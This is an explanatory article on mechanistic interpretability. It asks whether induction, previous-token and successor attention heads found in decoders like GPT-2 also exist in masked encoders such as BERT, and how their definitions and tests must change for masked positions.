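# Do induction, previous-token and successor heads exist in bidirectional encoders?

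## Encoders, decoders and the three attention-head roles

Attention heads move information from one position in a text to another. They are part of the transformer, the type of neural network behind most current language models. Researchers have named some heads after what they do. A previous-token head attends mainly to the position one place to the left. An induction head finds an earlier match for the current context and copies the token (a word or piece of a word) that fits there. A successor head produces the next item in an ordered series, such as Tuesday after Monday.

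Most of the work behind these names used decoders. Decoders, such as GPT-2 and Llama 2, are transformers in which each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions, and they learn by predicting the next token. In an encoder, every position can attend to every other. BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa are masked language models, which are encoders that learn by filling in tokens hidden behind a mask token.

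Whether the three roles exist in masked language models matters because naming a head's role implies several claims about it. For example, calling a BERT head an induction head because its attention map has a diagonal stripe implies that the head copies tokens, that an earlier head supplies the information it needs to find a match, and that the model would do worse on repeated text without it. Each of these claims may hold in GPT-2 and still be untested in BERT.

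### How an attention head works

A transformer keeps one running vector, called the residual stream, for each position in the text. It starts as an embedding of the token at that position, and every layer adds its output to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel, because it does no processing itself and later layers read from it what earlier layers wrote. An attention layer contains several heads that work in parallel. In most models, the next layer is an MLP, a small network that processes each position separately.

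The residual stream at position $i$ is a vector $x_i$. An attention head multiplies it by three learned matrices to get a query $q_i = W_Q x_i$, a key $k_i = W_K x_i$ and a value $v_i = W_V x_i$. The dot product of $q_i$ and $k_j$ gives a score for that pair of positions. A softmax turns the scores for position $i$ into attention weights $A_{ij}$, which are positive and add up to one. The head then sums the values $v_j$ weighted by $A_{ij}$, multiplies the sum by an output matrix $W_O$, and adds the result to $x_i$.

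The four matrices pair into two circuits. The QK circuit, the product of the query and key matrices, determines where the head attends. The OV circuit, the product of the output and value matrices, $W_{OV} = W_O W_V$, determines what the head writes when it attends there. Elhage and colleagues point out that the two are separable, because a source token has the same effect on any two positions that attend to it equally. Knowing where a head attends is therefore not enough to know what it writes.

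A head's effect on the model's predictions depends on the unembedding matrix $W_U$, which converts the final residual stream into logits, one score per token in the vocabulary. The product $W_U W_{OV} W_E$, where $W_E$ is the embedding matrix, is a table of how much attending to each token raises or lowers every token's logit. A vocabulary of 50,000 gives 2.5 billion entries, so in practice researchers summarise the table. Elhage and colleagues used its eigenvalues, and treated mostly positive ones as strong evidence, but not proof, that the head copies, meaning that tokens raise their own logits.

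Heads in different layers can also work together, because a later head reads the residual stream after an earlier head has changed it. This is called Q-composition when the earlier head's output enters the later head's query, and K-composition when it enters the key.

### Causal masks and masked tokens

A decoder works left to right because a causal mask sets each position's attention weights on later positions to zero. The output at each position predicts the next token. Since no position can see the token it must predict, the model can learn from a prediction at every position in a training text. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026), a survey of attention designs, describes this as the dominant arrangement for large language models.

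Next-token training doesn't work without the causal mask. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) explains that with several layers of two-sided attention, each word could indirectly "see itself", which would make prediction trivial. The model is therefore trained with some of the input hidden. The training procedure selects 15% of token positions at random. Of the selected tokens, it replaces 80% with the mask token and 10% with a random token, and leaves 10% unchanged. The model has to predict the original token at every selected position, and the other positions contribute nothing to the training loss. The random and unchanged tokens are meant to reduce the mismatch between training and later use, because the mask token never appears when people adapt the model to ordinary text.

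Devlin and colleagues call the smaller BERT model and OpenAI's first GPT nearly identical in architecture apart from the attention masking. This BERT model matches GPT in size and has 12 layers of 12 heads, for a total of 144 heads to examine. The larger BERT has 24 layers of 16 heads, for a total of 384. Each head has the same kinds of matrices as a decoder head.

At each position, a decoder receives the current token as input and predicts the next one. At a masked position, a masked language model predicts the token that the mask hides. Because the definition of an induction head starts from the current token, it needs restating before anyone can test for induction heads in a masked language model.

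### The induction circuit in a decoder

After a decoder reads "Marta Silva laughed when Marta", a two-layer circuit can predict "Silva" as the next word, even if the name never appeared in training. This example treats each word as one token.

The first head involved is a previous-token head in an early layer. From every position it attends one place to the left and writes that neighbour's identity into the residual stream:

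| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | Marta | Silva | laughed | when | Marta |
| Added by the previous-token head | (none) | Marta | Silva | laughed | when |

In a later layer, the induction head forms its query at position 5 from the current token, "Marta", and its keys from the information in the bottom row. The key at position 2 therefore encodes "preceded by Marta", which matches the query, so the head attends there. Position 1 holds "Marta" itself but does not match, because each key encodes the preceding token rather than the token at that position. The OV circuit then copies the information at position 2, which raises the logit of "Silva".

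The circuit needs two layers because an attention score depends only on the vectors at the two positions, and the vector at position 2 contains no information about position 1 until an earlier head writes it there. The previous-token head's output enters through the key, so this is K-composition.

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) reports evidence in GPT-2 of another way to implement induction. An earlier head attends from the second "Marta" to the first and copies its position number, and the induction head then attends to the position one after it. This is Q-composition, and it works only if the model adds position information to the residual stream. BERT adds position embeddings to its input, so a search of BERT that considered only previous-token heads feeding into keys could miss this type of circuit.

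### What the decoder experiments found

Elhage and colleagues found induction heads in transformers with two attention layers and no MLPs. They fed one such model a sequence of random tokens repeated three times, where ordinary language statistics don't help, and the heads still attended to the token that had followed the current one before. The weights were consistent with this behaviour, since the induction heads' eigenvalues were overwhelmingly positive in both the OV circuit and the matching part of the QK circuit. A later correction to one diagram showed that two of the induction heads also relied on a head that attends to the last several tokens, as well as the previous-token head.

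Olsson and colleagues extended this work to 34 decoders with up to 13 billion parameters. They defined an induction head as one that does two things on repeated random tokens. It attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current one (prefix matching), and its output raises the logit of the token it attends to (copying). They also claimed that such heads might account for most in-context learning, which is a model's improvement at a task or prediction because of material in its input, with no change to its weights. They measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th.

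In models with more than one layer, this measure jumped from under 0.15 to about 0.4 nats (a nat is a unit of log-probability) early in training, between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens. Induction heads formed in the same window. One-layer models showed neither change. Olsson and colleagues also altered the architecture so that each key could mix in the key of the preceding position, which removes the need for a separate previous-token head. With this change, a one-layer model made the jump too. Removing the induction heads from small models without MLPs eliminated almost all of their in-context learning. Olsson and colleagues ran no removal experiments on the largest models and rated their evidence there as mainly correlational.

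Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research independently tested how well the simple description fits, in work published alongside the paper. Replacing a previous-token head's attention with exact attention to the previous token recovered 99% of the loss that removing the head causes. For an induction head, a simple idealised pattern recovered about 65%, and matching on two preceding tokens added another 10%. The textbook account of induction heads is therefore good, but it leaves out a fair amount of what they do.

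Later work has narrowed the claim about in-context learning. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads with function vector heads, whose output encodes the task that a prompt's examples demonstrate. They tested 12 decoders of 70 million to 7 billion parameters on prompts with ten worked examples. Some heads score highly on both measures, so Yin and Steinhardt spared the top function vector heads when they removed induction heads. In models above one billion parameters, this reduced accuracy about as much as removing random heads. Removing function vector heads reduced it much more. On Olsson and colleagues' measure of in-context learning, however, removing induction heads did more damage than removing function vector heads in models above 345 million parameters, though the difference shrank with scale. A model's ability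 to learn from examples in a prompt is therefore poor evidence, on its own, that it relies on induction heads.

The role of induction heads in literal copying is better supported. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) still calls them a central copying mechanism. It counts 13 to 15 of them in ordinary decoders with 1.7 billion parameters, using short sequences and a cut-off of 0.3 for average attention to the expected token. The count depends on the cut-off.

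An attention head is a successor head if, when it attends to an item in an ordered series, it raises the logit of the next item more than that of any other item in the series. For example, "January" gives "February" and "first" gives "second". In *Successor Heads*, Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023) found such heads in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama 2, all decoders, at sizes from 31 million to 12 billion parameters.

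### Three grades of evidence

Evidence that a head plays one of these roles can come from its attention pattern, the effects of intervening on it, or its weights. These kinds of evidence support different conclusions, and much confusion comes from treating one kind as another.

Attention patterns are the easiest evidence to collect. Yin and Steinhardt's induction score uses 50 random tokens followed by the same 50 again, and averages the attention from each token in the second copy to the token after its first occurrence. A score like this covers every head in a model within minutes, but it measures only the QK side. In their models with more than 16 layers, Olsson and colleagues found a few heads that scored well on prefix matching but had negative copying scores, meaning they attended to the right token and lowered its logit. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026), which traces heads back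 to the training examples that formed them, had less success when its measure of induction used only the matching pattern and left out the value and output matrices. Heads also often put most of their weight on a default token when nothing matches, and that token's value vector tends to be small, so a high attention weight may move almost no information.

Causal evidence comes from changing a head's output and observing how the model's predictions change. The simplest method is ablation, which replaces the output with something uninformative. Zero has no special meaning inside a network, so replacing the output with zeros can push the model into states it never normally enters. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains that substituting the head's average output, or its output on some other input, removes only the information that varies between inputs and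 keeps the constant part.

Activation patching is more targeted. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give the example of two prompts, "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The experimenter runs the model on one prompt, saves a component's activations, inserts them into a run on the other, and checks whether the answer shifts between Rome and Paris. Inserting activations from a corrupted prompt into a clean run shows which components are necessary for the behaviour, while inserting clean activations into a corrupted run shows which are sufficient to restore it. In their toy circuit for completing "Nobel Peace" with "Prize", a previous-token head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron combines the two. The necessity test finds both the head and the neuron, but the sufficiency test finds only the neuron. A variant called path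 patching lets the change reach only one later component, so the experimenter can check whether a particular previous-token head feeds a particular induction head.

Both large and small ablation effects can mislead. Other heads sometimes compensate when one is removed, so a modest drop in performance does not rule out a role for that head. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a case in which backup heads compensated for about 70% of the lost contribution. A large drop, meanwhile, may have little to do with the role being tested. Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, ablated five heads chosen by attention pattern in the decoder OLMo 1B, and accuracy at continuing ordered series fell by 81 percentage points. Removing randomly chosen heads from the same layers lowered accuracy by 57.5 points on average, so the effect was far less specific to the chosen heads than the 81-point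 drop alone would suggest.

Reading the weights means multiplying out the QK or OV matrices, as in the eigenvalue test for copying. It shows what a head would do with any token it attended to, including tokens absent from the test prompts. It cannot show that the model uses the head. It also gets much harder once MLP layers are involved, which is why Olsson and colleagues defined induction heads by behaviour.

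The logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced, is a related tool. It applies the unembedding matrix to the residual stream partway through the model to show which tokens the model would predict if it stopped there. Multiplying one head's output by the same matrix shows which tokens that head directly promotes on a given input. A weak result is hard to interpret, because later layers may transform what the head wrote. One head in Olsson and colleagues' 40-layer model helps with translation and scores 0.85 on prefix matching but only 0.20 on copying, and they guess that later layers do the remaining processing.

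Even among decoders, a head role found in one model may not have the same function in another. Xu tested sentences of the form "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a book to", where the right answer is "Mary". Ablating the previous-token heads in Pythia 1B cut accuracy by 82 points, from 90.4%, but ablating the heads with the same pattern in OLMo 1B raised it by 6 points. Pythia also has heads that attend from the end of the sentence to the correct name, as expected of heads that produce the answer, but ablating them raised accuracy by 7 points.

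An encoder differs from all of these models in its mask and training task. Elhage and colleagues explicitly excluded BERT, and Catruna and Radoi (2026) caution in *Induction in Both Directions* that decoder mechanisms may not transfer directly to models that fill in masked tokens. They then checked this using attention patterns, ablations and weights together. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that the choice of metric and corruption method could change which components seem to matter, but its experiments also covered only decoders, of up to 6 billion parameters.

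## Defining the roles when the model sees both sides

In a decoder, an induction head's query comes from the current token, such as the second "Marta" in the earlier example. A masked language model has no such token at the position it must fill. Every masked position carries the same embedding, so the query has to come from what earlier heads write there, as Catruna and Radoi point out. The token to copy is also at a different distance from the query. A standard decoder test run unchanged on BERT therefore measures attention to the wrong token.

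### From the following token to the aligned token

Suppose a text reads "red fox ran home and red fox ran home", with one token per word. The second copy of the phrase starts five positions after the first.

A decoder predicts the second "ran", at position 8, from the "fox" at position 7. Its induction head attends from position 7 to position 3, the token after the earlier "fox", and copies "ran". A masked language model instead receives "red fox ran home and red fox MASK home" and predicts the missing token at position 8 itself, so an induction head in this model should attend from position 8 to position 3. In the grid below, rows are the positions that attend and columns are the positions they attend to.

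| | 1 red | 2 fox | 3 ran | 4 home | 5 and |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **6 red** | | | | | |
| **7 fox** | | | decoder's target | | |
| **8 MASK** | | | encoder's target | | |
| **9 home** | | | | | |

Let $P$ be the distance between the copies, here five. From a position $i$ in the second copy, a decoder's induction head attends to position $i-P+1$, with weight $A_{i,\,i-P+1}$. In the masked model, the relevant weight is $A_{m,\,m-P}$, where $m$ is the masked position. The token at $m-P$ is the aligned token, because it holds the same place in its copy as the mask does in the other.

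The difference of one position matters because the decoder's formula picks column 4 at row 8, and copying the token there would give "red fox home home". The decoder's attention from position 7 to position 3 has no obvious use in a masked model, since the output at position 7 predicts the token at position 7. A BERT head could therefore fill in repeated text correctly and still score zero on a decoder's induction measure.

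Aligned tokens occupy the same position in each copy of a repeat, but they need not be identical. In *Induction Meets Biology*, Pomerants, Nikankin and colleagues (2026) study masked language models of proteins, in which each token is an amino acid. Natural proteins contain approximate repeats, segments whose copies differ slightly because of mutations. In these repeats, they mask only positions where both copies have the same amino acid, so the aligned token is the correct answer, but where an adjacent amino acid differs between the copies.

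### What earlier heads must write

Before the first attention layer, the vector at position 8 contains the mask embedding and, in BERT, a position embedding. It contains nothing about "fox" or "home". The vector at position 3 contains "ran" and its own position. Nothing in the two vectors marks them as a pair. A previous-token head and its mirror image, a next-token head, can supply what is missing:

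| | Position 3 (source) | Position 8 (mask) |
|---|---|---|
| Own token | ran | MASK |
| Added by the previous-token head | fox | fox |
| Added by the next-token head | home | home |

The last two rows are now the same at both positions, so a later head can match position 8 to position 3. Its OV circuit then has to copy position 3's first row, "ran", rather than the neighbours' identities used for the match.

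In symbols, leaving out position embeddings, normalisation, MLPs and all other heads, the two vectors are

$$x_8 = e_{\text{MASK}} + W^{\text{prev}}_{OV} e_{\text{fox}} + W^{\text{next}}_{OV} e_{\text{home}}$$

$$x_3 = e_{\text{ran}} + W^{\text{prev}}_{OV} e_{\text{fox}} + W^{\text{next}}_{OV} e_{\text{home}}$$

The later head's attention score is $x_8^\top W_Q^\top W_K x_3$, which expands into nine terms. Two of them match tokens, one with "fox" on both sides and one with "home" on both sides. The three terms with $e_{\text{MASK}}$ on the query side are the same for every mask in the text, so they cannot direct different masks to different sources. In a decoder, K-composition is enough because the query at position 7 already contains $e_{\text{fox}}$, but this circuit also needs Q-composition. Catruna and Radoi measured both kinds of composition in small masked models.

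One matching neighbour can be enough for a head to find the earlier token. If the later text were "grey fox MASK slowly", only the left neighbour would match "red fox ran home", but a head that used the previous-token information could still find "ran". The definition of an encoder induction head should therefore allow matches on the left, the right or both.

The neighbours must be visible, however. If position 7 is masked too, the previous-token head can write only the mask embedding at position 8. This happens regularly in BERT's training, since the mask token covers about 12% of positions. It is better to avoid this in a test, as Catruna and Radoi do by masking non-adjacent positions and leaving the source copy intact.

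Two-sided attention also allows a mechanism that no decoder can use. Position 2 can attend to position 3, so a next-token head can write "ran" at position 2, alongside the embedding of "fox". A later head could then attend from the mask to that earlier "fox" and copy the "ran" stored there. This is V-composition, because the earlier head's output enters through the later head's value. The model would fill the mask correctly, but the later head would attend one position to the left of the aligned token. The heads that Catruna and Radoi found attend to the aligned token itself, so this mechanism is worth checking for but is not the expected one. It is one reason to also record attention to the aligned token's neighbours, as Chen and Yeh did for BERT in *Exploring Induction Heads*.

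### The source can lie on either side

In "red fox MASK home and red fox ran home", the mask is at position 3 and the source at position 8. The neighbour information is the same as before, with the two positions swapped. Apart from position embeddings, the match works the same way. The target is now row 3, column 8, a cell that a causal mask would block.

An encoder's induction score should therefore include $A_{m,\,m+P}$ when the mask is in the first copy. Catruna and Radoi score the two cases separately, as forward induction (source on the left) and reverse induction (source on the right). Chen and Yeh also repeated a sequence of random tokens three times and masked a token in the middle copy, which left an aligned token on each side. A head may split its attention between these two tokens, in which case a score that counts only one side would understate the head's role.

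Decoder definitions often include a rule for choosing between several matches. The formal version of the task in Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, defines the answer as the token after the rightmost previous occurrence of the current token. There is no equally natural rule for an encoder, where the nearest match may lie in either direction. A test can avoid the problem by using sequences in which all matches give the same answer.

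### Why one layer should not be enough

An encoder's induction circuit needs two layers for the same reason as a decoder's. In the first layer, a mask token's attention scores cannot depend on whether its neighbours match those of another token, because no head has yet moved information about neighbours.

A single layer can still use weaker strategies. If the copies are always the same distance apart, a head can attend that many positions away without matching any tokens, so a careful test varies the distance. A head can also spread its attention over all the visible tokens and raise each one's logit a little. Olsson and colleagues chose random tokens partly to rule out a related shortcut, in which a head copies whichever earlier token would plausibly fit next in ordinary language.

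Sanford and colleagues prove a more general limit. They measure the size of a one-layer transformer as $hmp$, where $h$ is the number of heads, $m$ the width of the vectors and $p$ the number of bits of precision. If the model solves the decoder's induction task on sequences of length $n$, $hmp$ must grow at least in proportion to $n$. A two-layer transformer can solve the task with a fixed number of heads, a fixed width, and precision that grows only as $\log n$.

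The proof turns the model into a way of sending messages. Alice has a list of $k$ bits, and Bob has an index $i^*$. Alice sends Bob one message, after which Bob must name the bit at place $i^*$. No method can always succeed with a message shorter than $k$ bits. Now build a sequence that alternates Bob's symbols with Alice's bits and ends in a question mark. Bob's symbols are all 0, except for a question mark just before bit $i^*$. If Alice's bits are 1, 0, 1 and Bob's index is 2, the sequence is

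0 1 ? 0 0 1 ?

The correct output for the induction task is the token that followed the earlier question mark, which is 0, Alice's second bit. In a one-layer model, each head's output at the last position is a weighted average over the sequence, so Alice can summarise the contribution of all her bits in one vector and one number per head, or roughly $hmp$ bits in total. Bob adds the contribution of the other symbols and computes the answer. Since Alice's message must have at least $k$ bits, $hmp$ must be at least proportional to $k$, and so to $n$.

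This argument does not depend on a causal mask. The softmax in the proof runs over all $n$ positions, and only the output at the last position matters, which can attend to everything in a decoder too. The task still follows the decoder setup, where the model predicts at a visible question mark, but we can easily adapt it by adding a mask token after the final question mark and taking the prediction there. Both players know the mask token's query, so the average splits between them as before and the same kind of bound follows. It also follows if we move the final question mark and the mask token to the front, which puts the source on their right. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) restates the original bound and notes that the induction task has several variants, each with a slightly different solution.

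The theorem is less useful at the scale of real experiments. A wide enough layer could in principle gather the whole text at the mask and leave the search to the computation that follows, and the bound only specifies how wide that layer must be as texts get longer. Catruna and Radoi's models have 16 heads and a width of 512, whose product is 8,192 even before multiplying by the precision, and their sequences are only 512 tokens long, so the bound is far too weak to exclude a one-layer solution. The better reason to expect one layer to fail is that a first-layer head cannot match neighbours, and their one-layer masked models did score close to zero.

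### Behavioural and mechanistic definitions

The term "induction head" has had two meanings since the original decoder papers, and Alexandre Variengien distinguishes them in *Some common confusion about induction heads*. The mechanistic definition refers to a circuit in which a previous-token head feeds a later head that matches and copies. The behavioural definition refers to what a head does on repeated random tokens, regardless of the mechanism.

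To score prefix matching, Olsson and colleagues repeat 25 random tokens four times and average the attention from each token to the tokens that followed its earlier occurrences. To score copying, they compute the share of the head's total logit increase that goes to the token it attends to. An encoder version has to measure both the attention to the aligned token and the rise in that token's logit at the mask.

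Chen and Yeh describe their definition as behavioural. It is looser than Olsson and colleagues' because it accepts either prefix matching or copying instead of requiring both. Chen and Yeh's score uses only attention weights, so it does not test the OV circuit.

Pomerants and colleagues include both parts in their score for protein models:

$$\text{Induction}_h = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\text{PM}_h + \text{Copying}_h\right)$$

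The pattern-matching part, $\text{PM}_h$, is the average attention between aligned positions, in both directions. The copying part takes the token that receives the most attention from the mask and uses the logit lens to measure how strongly the head's output promotes it, relative to the other tokens in the sequence. Combining the two improves on attention alone, but a head that matches perfectly and copies nothing still gets an average score of 0.5. The pattern-matching part also barely measures attention from the mask, because in a repeat of 20 amino acids only one of the 40 pairs starts there. Most of the others link two visible and often identical tokens, so a duplicate-token head can score well on them. The copying score can also be high when the head promotes the most-attended token but that token isn't the aligned one. It is safer to report the two parts separately, with both measured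 from the mask to the aligned token.

A high behavioural score doesn't show how a head works. Variengien describes four heads in GPT-2 small that rank in the top 10% for both prefix matching and copying. On sentences where the model has to supply one of two names, two of these heads copy the right name to the end of the sentence, while the other two influence them indirectly through a third group of heads. Variengien also reports that some heads in the same model depend heavily on distant context but score low on the induction measure, so the score can miss heads too. Testing on random tokens removes everything else a head might respond to, which makes a positive result easier to interpret but gives little evidence of what the head does on ordinary text.

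A mechanistic claim about an encoder must also show that earlier heads write neighbour information at the mask and at the source, that the later head's QK circuit matches the two, and that its OV circuit copies the source token. *Behavioral and mechanistic definitions often confuse AI*, a post on the Alignment Forum, defines the decoder version as copying by either Q- or K-composition, but the circuit in the "red fox" example needs both.

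Weight-based tests need the same change. Olsson and colleagues check for prefix matching in the weights by multiplying out the path in which the key comes from a previous-token head and the query straight from the token embedding. That embedding is the same at every mask, so their measure would show nothing useful there. The encoder version has to pass both the query and the key through the previous-token head, then repeat the calculation for next-token heads.

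### Previous-token and successor heads

Olsson and colleagues score previous-token heads by averaging the attention weight $A_{i,\,i-1}$ over ordinary text, and this works unchanged in encoders such as BERT. Averaging $A_{i,\,i+1}$ instead gives a score for next-token heads, which a causal mask rules out in a decoder. For the induction circuit, the head must behave this way at masked positions as well as visible ones, so it is worth averaging over the two kinds of position separately.

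Pomerants and colleagues use a broader category, relative-position heads, which attend at a fixed offset to the left or right. They score each head by how consistent its offset is, regardless of the offset's size. A head that always attends seven places to the right would score as highly as a previous-token head, so a high score alone can't identify a previous-token or next-token head.

Gould and colleagues define a successor head by its weights, without reference to the causal mask. They pass each item in a series through the embedding, the first MLP, the head's OV matrix and the unembedding. A head qualifies if the next item ranks first in the output for more than half of the test tokens, which include numbers, number words, days, months and letters.

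An experimenter can run the same calculation on an encoder, but the head would have a different role there. A decoder predicts "Tuesday" from the position of "Monday", so its successor head can attend to the current token. An encoder makes its prediction at the mask, so the head has to attend to a neighbouring item. If that item is on the right, as in "MASK Wednesday", the correct answer is the item before it. Unless earlier layers have marked which side of the mask "Wednesday" is on, a head's OV circuit writes the same output for it either way, so a single head cannot produce "Thursday" when "Wednesday" is on the left and "Tuesday" when it is on the right.

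Gould and colleagues found that successor heads favour items later than the correct one over earlier items, so they are especially unsuited to counting down. An encoder might therefore have separate predecessor heads, and a test that always puts the known item on the left would not reveal them.

Attention patterns don't reliably identify successor heads, even in decoders. Xu screened three decoders for heads that attend strongly to the current item. The top candidates in OLMo and OLMoE put at least 78% of their attention on it, but Pythia 1B's top candidate put 91% on the previous token and 7% on the current one. All three models continued between 76% and 81% of the series correctly. The screen may have selected the Pythia head because its attention is concentrated, in which case it may not be a successor head. In an encoder, attention to the current position would be even less informative,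 because a masked position contains no item to increment.

Failing to find a role is weak evidence that it is absent unless the model can do the task the role is for. A model that cannot complete a series of months may have no use for successor heads. The same code should also find the role in a decoder known to have it. With both checks in place, the definitions and the conditions for absence are as follows.

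| Role | Decoder definition | Encoder counterpart | What would count as absence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token head | Attends mainly to the position one place to the left | The same, at both masked and visible positions; a next-token head does this to the right | No head in any layer attends mainly one place to the left on ordinary text; a separate check covers the right |
| Induction head | Attends to the token after an earlier occurrence of the current token, and raises that token's logit | Attends from the mask to the aligned token on either side, by matching neighbours, and raises that token's logit at the mask | The model fills masks in repeated random text, but no head both attends to the aligned token and copies it, and ablating the heads that attend there does no more damage than ablating random heads |
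| Successor head | OV circuit raises the next item above all others in the series, for more than half of the test items | The same OV test, with attention from the mask to an item on its left; a predecessor head does the reverse for an item on its right | The model completes masked series, but no head passes the OV test for more than half of the items; predecessor heads need their own test |

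## Testing for previous-token and next-token heads

Previous-token and next-token heads are the easiest head types to test for in an encoder, because the basic score needs only attention weights and ordinary text. A researcher runs the model on a few hundred passages, averages each head's attention weight on the token one place to the left and one place to the right, and lists the heads that score above a cut-off. BERT clearly has heads of both kinds. Researchers need further tests to learn whether these heads pass information to a later matching head, as previous-token heads do in a decoder's induction circuit.

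### Computing an offset score

Let $S_{-1}$ be a head's average attention weight on the token to the left and $S_{+1}$ its average attention weight on the token to the right. On a heatmap whose rows are the attending positions, a previous-token head appears as a line just below the main diagonal. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) identifies one this way in the first layer of a small decoder. An encoder can also have next-token heads, which appear as a line just above the diagonal.

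BERT's input has extra tokens that complicate the average. A [CLS] token starts the input, and a [SEP] token ends each passage in it. Here are invented weights for one head on a four-word text:

| | [CLS] | the | old | dog | slept | [SEP] |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **the** | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| **old** | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| **dog** | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
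| **slept** | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.60 |

Three words have another word to their left, and their attention weights on that word are 0.55, 0.70 and 0.20, so the mean, $S_{-1}$, is 0.48. The three weights on the word to the right are 0.10, 0.05 and 0.05, so $S_{+1}$ is 0.07. With a cut-off of 0.5, this head narrowly fails to qualify as a previous-token head.

The result changes if we ignore the special tokens. *AttentionViz* (2023), a visualisation tool, lets users hide them and rescales the remaining weights in each row to add up to one. Here that raises $S_{-1}$ to 0.73, well above the cut-off. It also triples $S_{+1}$ to 0.21, almost entirely because of the first row, where only 0.20 of the weight had been on words. Dividing the total weight on neighbours by the total weight on words gives such rows less influence, and yields 0.76 for $S_{-1}$ and 0.11 for $S_{+1}$.

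The raw score measures the share of the head's total attention that goes to the neighbour, while the rescaled score measures the share of its attention to words that goes there. Both are valid, and it is best to report both, along with the share of attention that goes to special tokens.

*What Does BERT Look At?* (Clark et al., 2019) reports that over half of the attention in BERT's layers 6 to 10 goes to [SEP], and suggests that heads attend there when their usual function doesn't apply. For example, in a head that links direct objects to their verbs, most words that aren't nouns attend to [SEP]. From layer 5 onwards, small changes in the attention to [SEP] also have little effect on BERT's predictions. A head could therefore have a low raw score because it attends to the previous token only some of the time, and the average alone would not show this.

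### Choosing a cut-off

Researchers have used different criteria. Clark and colleagues list heads that put, on average, more than 50% of their attention on one neighbour. Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, instead require a head's largest weight to fall on a particular offset at least 90% of the time. In the example, the largest weight falls on the previous word in two rows out of three, or in all three once we hide the special tokens. The 90% rule measures how consistently a head favours one offset, while the average also depends on how concentrated its attention is.

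A third option is to divide the weight by what uniform attention would give. In *The heads hypothesis*, Pande, Budhraja and colleagues (2021) divide the average weight on a set of target tokens by the average weight on all tokens. If the target is a single neighbour, the ratio is $nA_{i,\,i-1}$ for an input of $n$ tokens. The same 50% weight therefore gives a ratio of 64 in a 128-token passage and 10 in a 20-token sentence. With a cut-off of 3, which they use in one illustration, a head would qualify in the longer passage with only 2.3% of its weight on the neighbour. Ratios like this are useful for comparing roles with different numbers of targets, but a cut-off chosen for one text length shouldn't be used for another.

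The same caution applies to the decoder cut-offs in Xu's *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026), which assigns a head to a class at 30 times the uniform level and includes it in a previous-token circuit at 100 times. A head's ratio to the uniform level cannot exceed the number of tokens under the stated formula, and Xu's synthetic test uses 256 tokens. Xu reports previous-token values of a million or more, so the computed baseline must differ from the stated one. Anyone borrowing these cut-offs should recompute them first.

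Averages can also hide variation between texts. Pande and colleagues show a BERT head whose average ratio exceeds 3 only because of a few extreme inputs. They assign a role only if a one-sided significance test across many inputs supports a mean above the cut-off. This reduces the risk that a head passes because of an unrepresentative sample, but a head with a small but consistent preference can still pass if the cut-off is low. Plotting the scores for individual passages is a simple additional check.

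A head can also score high because it tracks grammar. In Clark and colleagues' tests, the best head for linking a noun modifier to its noun was right 70.4% of the time, but always choosing the next word was right 70.2% of the time. A head that tracks this relation will look like a next-token head on text with many noun compounds. Scoring the head again on random tokens helps to tell the two apart, because a head that depends on position should keep its pattern without grammar. This second score is also more relevant to induction tests, which use random tokens.

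### Repeating the score at masked positions

Masked positions need a separate score because the encoder's induction circuit depends on what these heads do there. This score comes from masking one token at a time, or several non-adjacent ones, rerunning the model, and averaging $A_{m,\,m-1}$ and $A_{m,\,m+1}$ over many masked positions $m$.

A head's previous-token or next-token score may well differ between masked and visible tokens. In BERT's first layer, a head that attends to its neighbour based on position alone should behave as usual at a mask, but a head that also responds to the current word is missing that part of its input. In later layers, the vectors at masked and visible tokens can differ in many other ways.

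Clark and colleagues left all the words visible, so their counts do not show how the heads behave at masks. Hoover, Strobelt and Gehrmann (2019), in *EXBERT*, masked "escape" in the sentence "The girl ran to a local pub to escape the din of her city". In an early layer of BERT, the mask's largest attention weight was on itself. This example is only one sentence and does not test individual positional heads, but it suggests that scores from visible text are not enough.

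### What researchers found in BERT

Clark and colleagues ran the smaller BERT model on 1,000 random Wikipedia segments of up to 128 tokens. Of its 144 heads, four put more than half their attention on the previous token, and five on the next:

| Role | Heads above 50% | Layers |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 4 | 2, 4, 7, 8 |
| Next-token | 5 | 1, 2, 2, 3, 6 |

Uniform attention over 128 tokens would put less than 1% on each, so these are very strong preferences. The count is conservative because it leaves out any head that puts 40% of its attention on a neighbour and most of the rest on [SEP].

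Hoover and colleagues looked more closely at one next-token head. Their tool takes a head's output at one word and searches an annotated copy of *The Wizard of Oz* for the 50 places where that head's output is most similar. In all 50 matches for the word "of" in the sentence above, head 2-0 attended most to the following word. Their numbering starts from zero, so this head is in the third layer, where Clark and colleagues also found a next-token head.

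The 50 out of 50 is weaker evidence of consistency than it sounds, because the search selected places that resembled the starting example. The matches tended to be prepositions, like "of", and often came before a possessive such as "his" or "its", as "of" comes before "her". The head's output therefore carries information about the words involved as well as their positions. An induction circuit needs similar information, but with enough detail to distinguish individual tokens, not just parts of speech.

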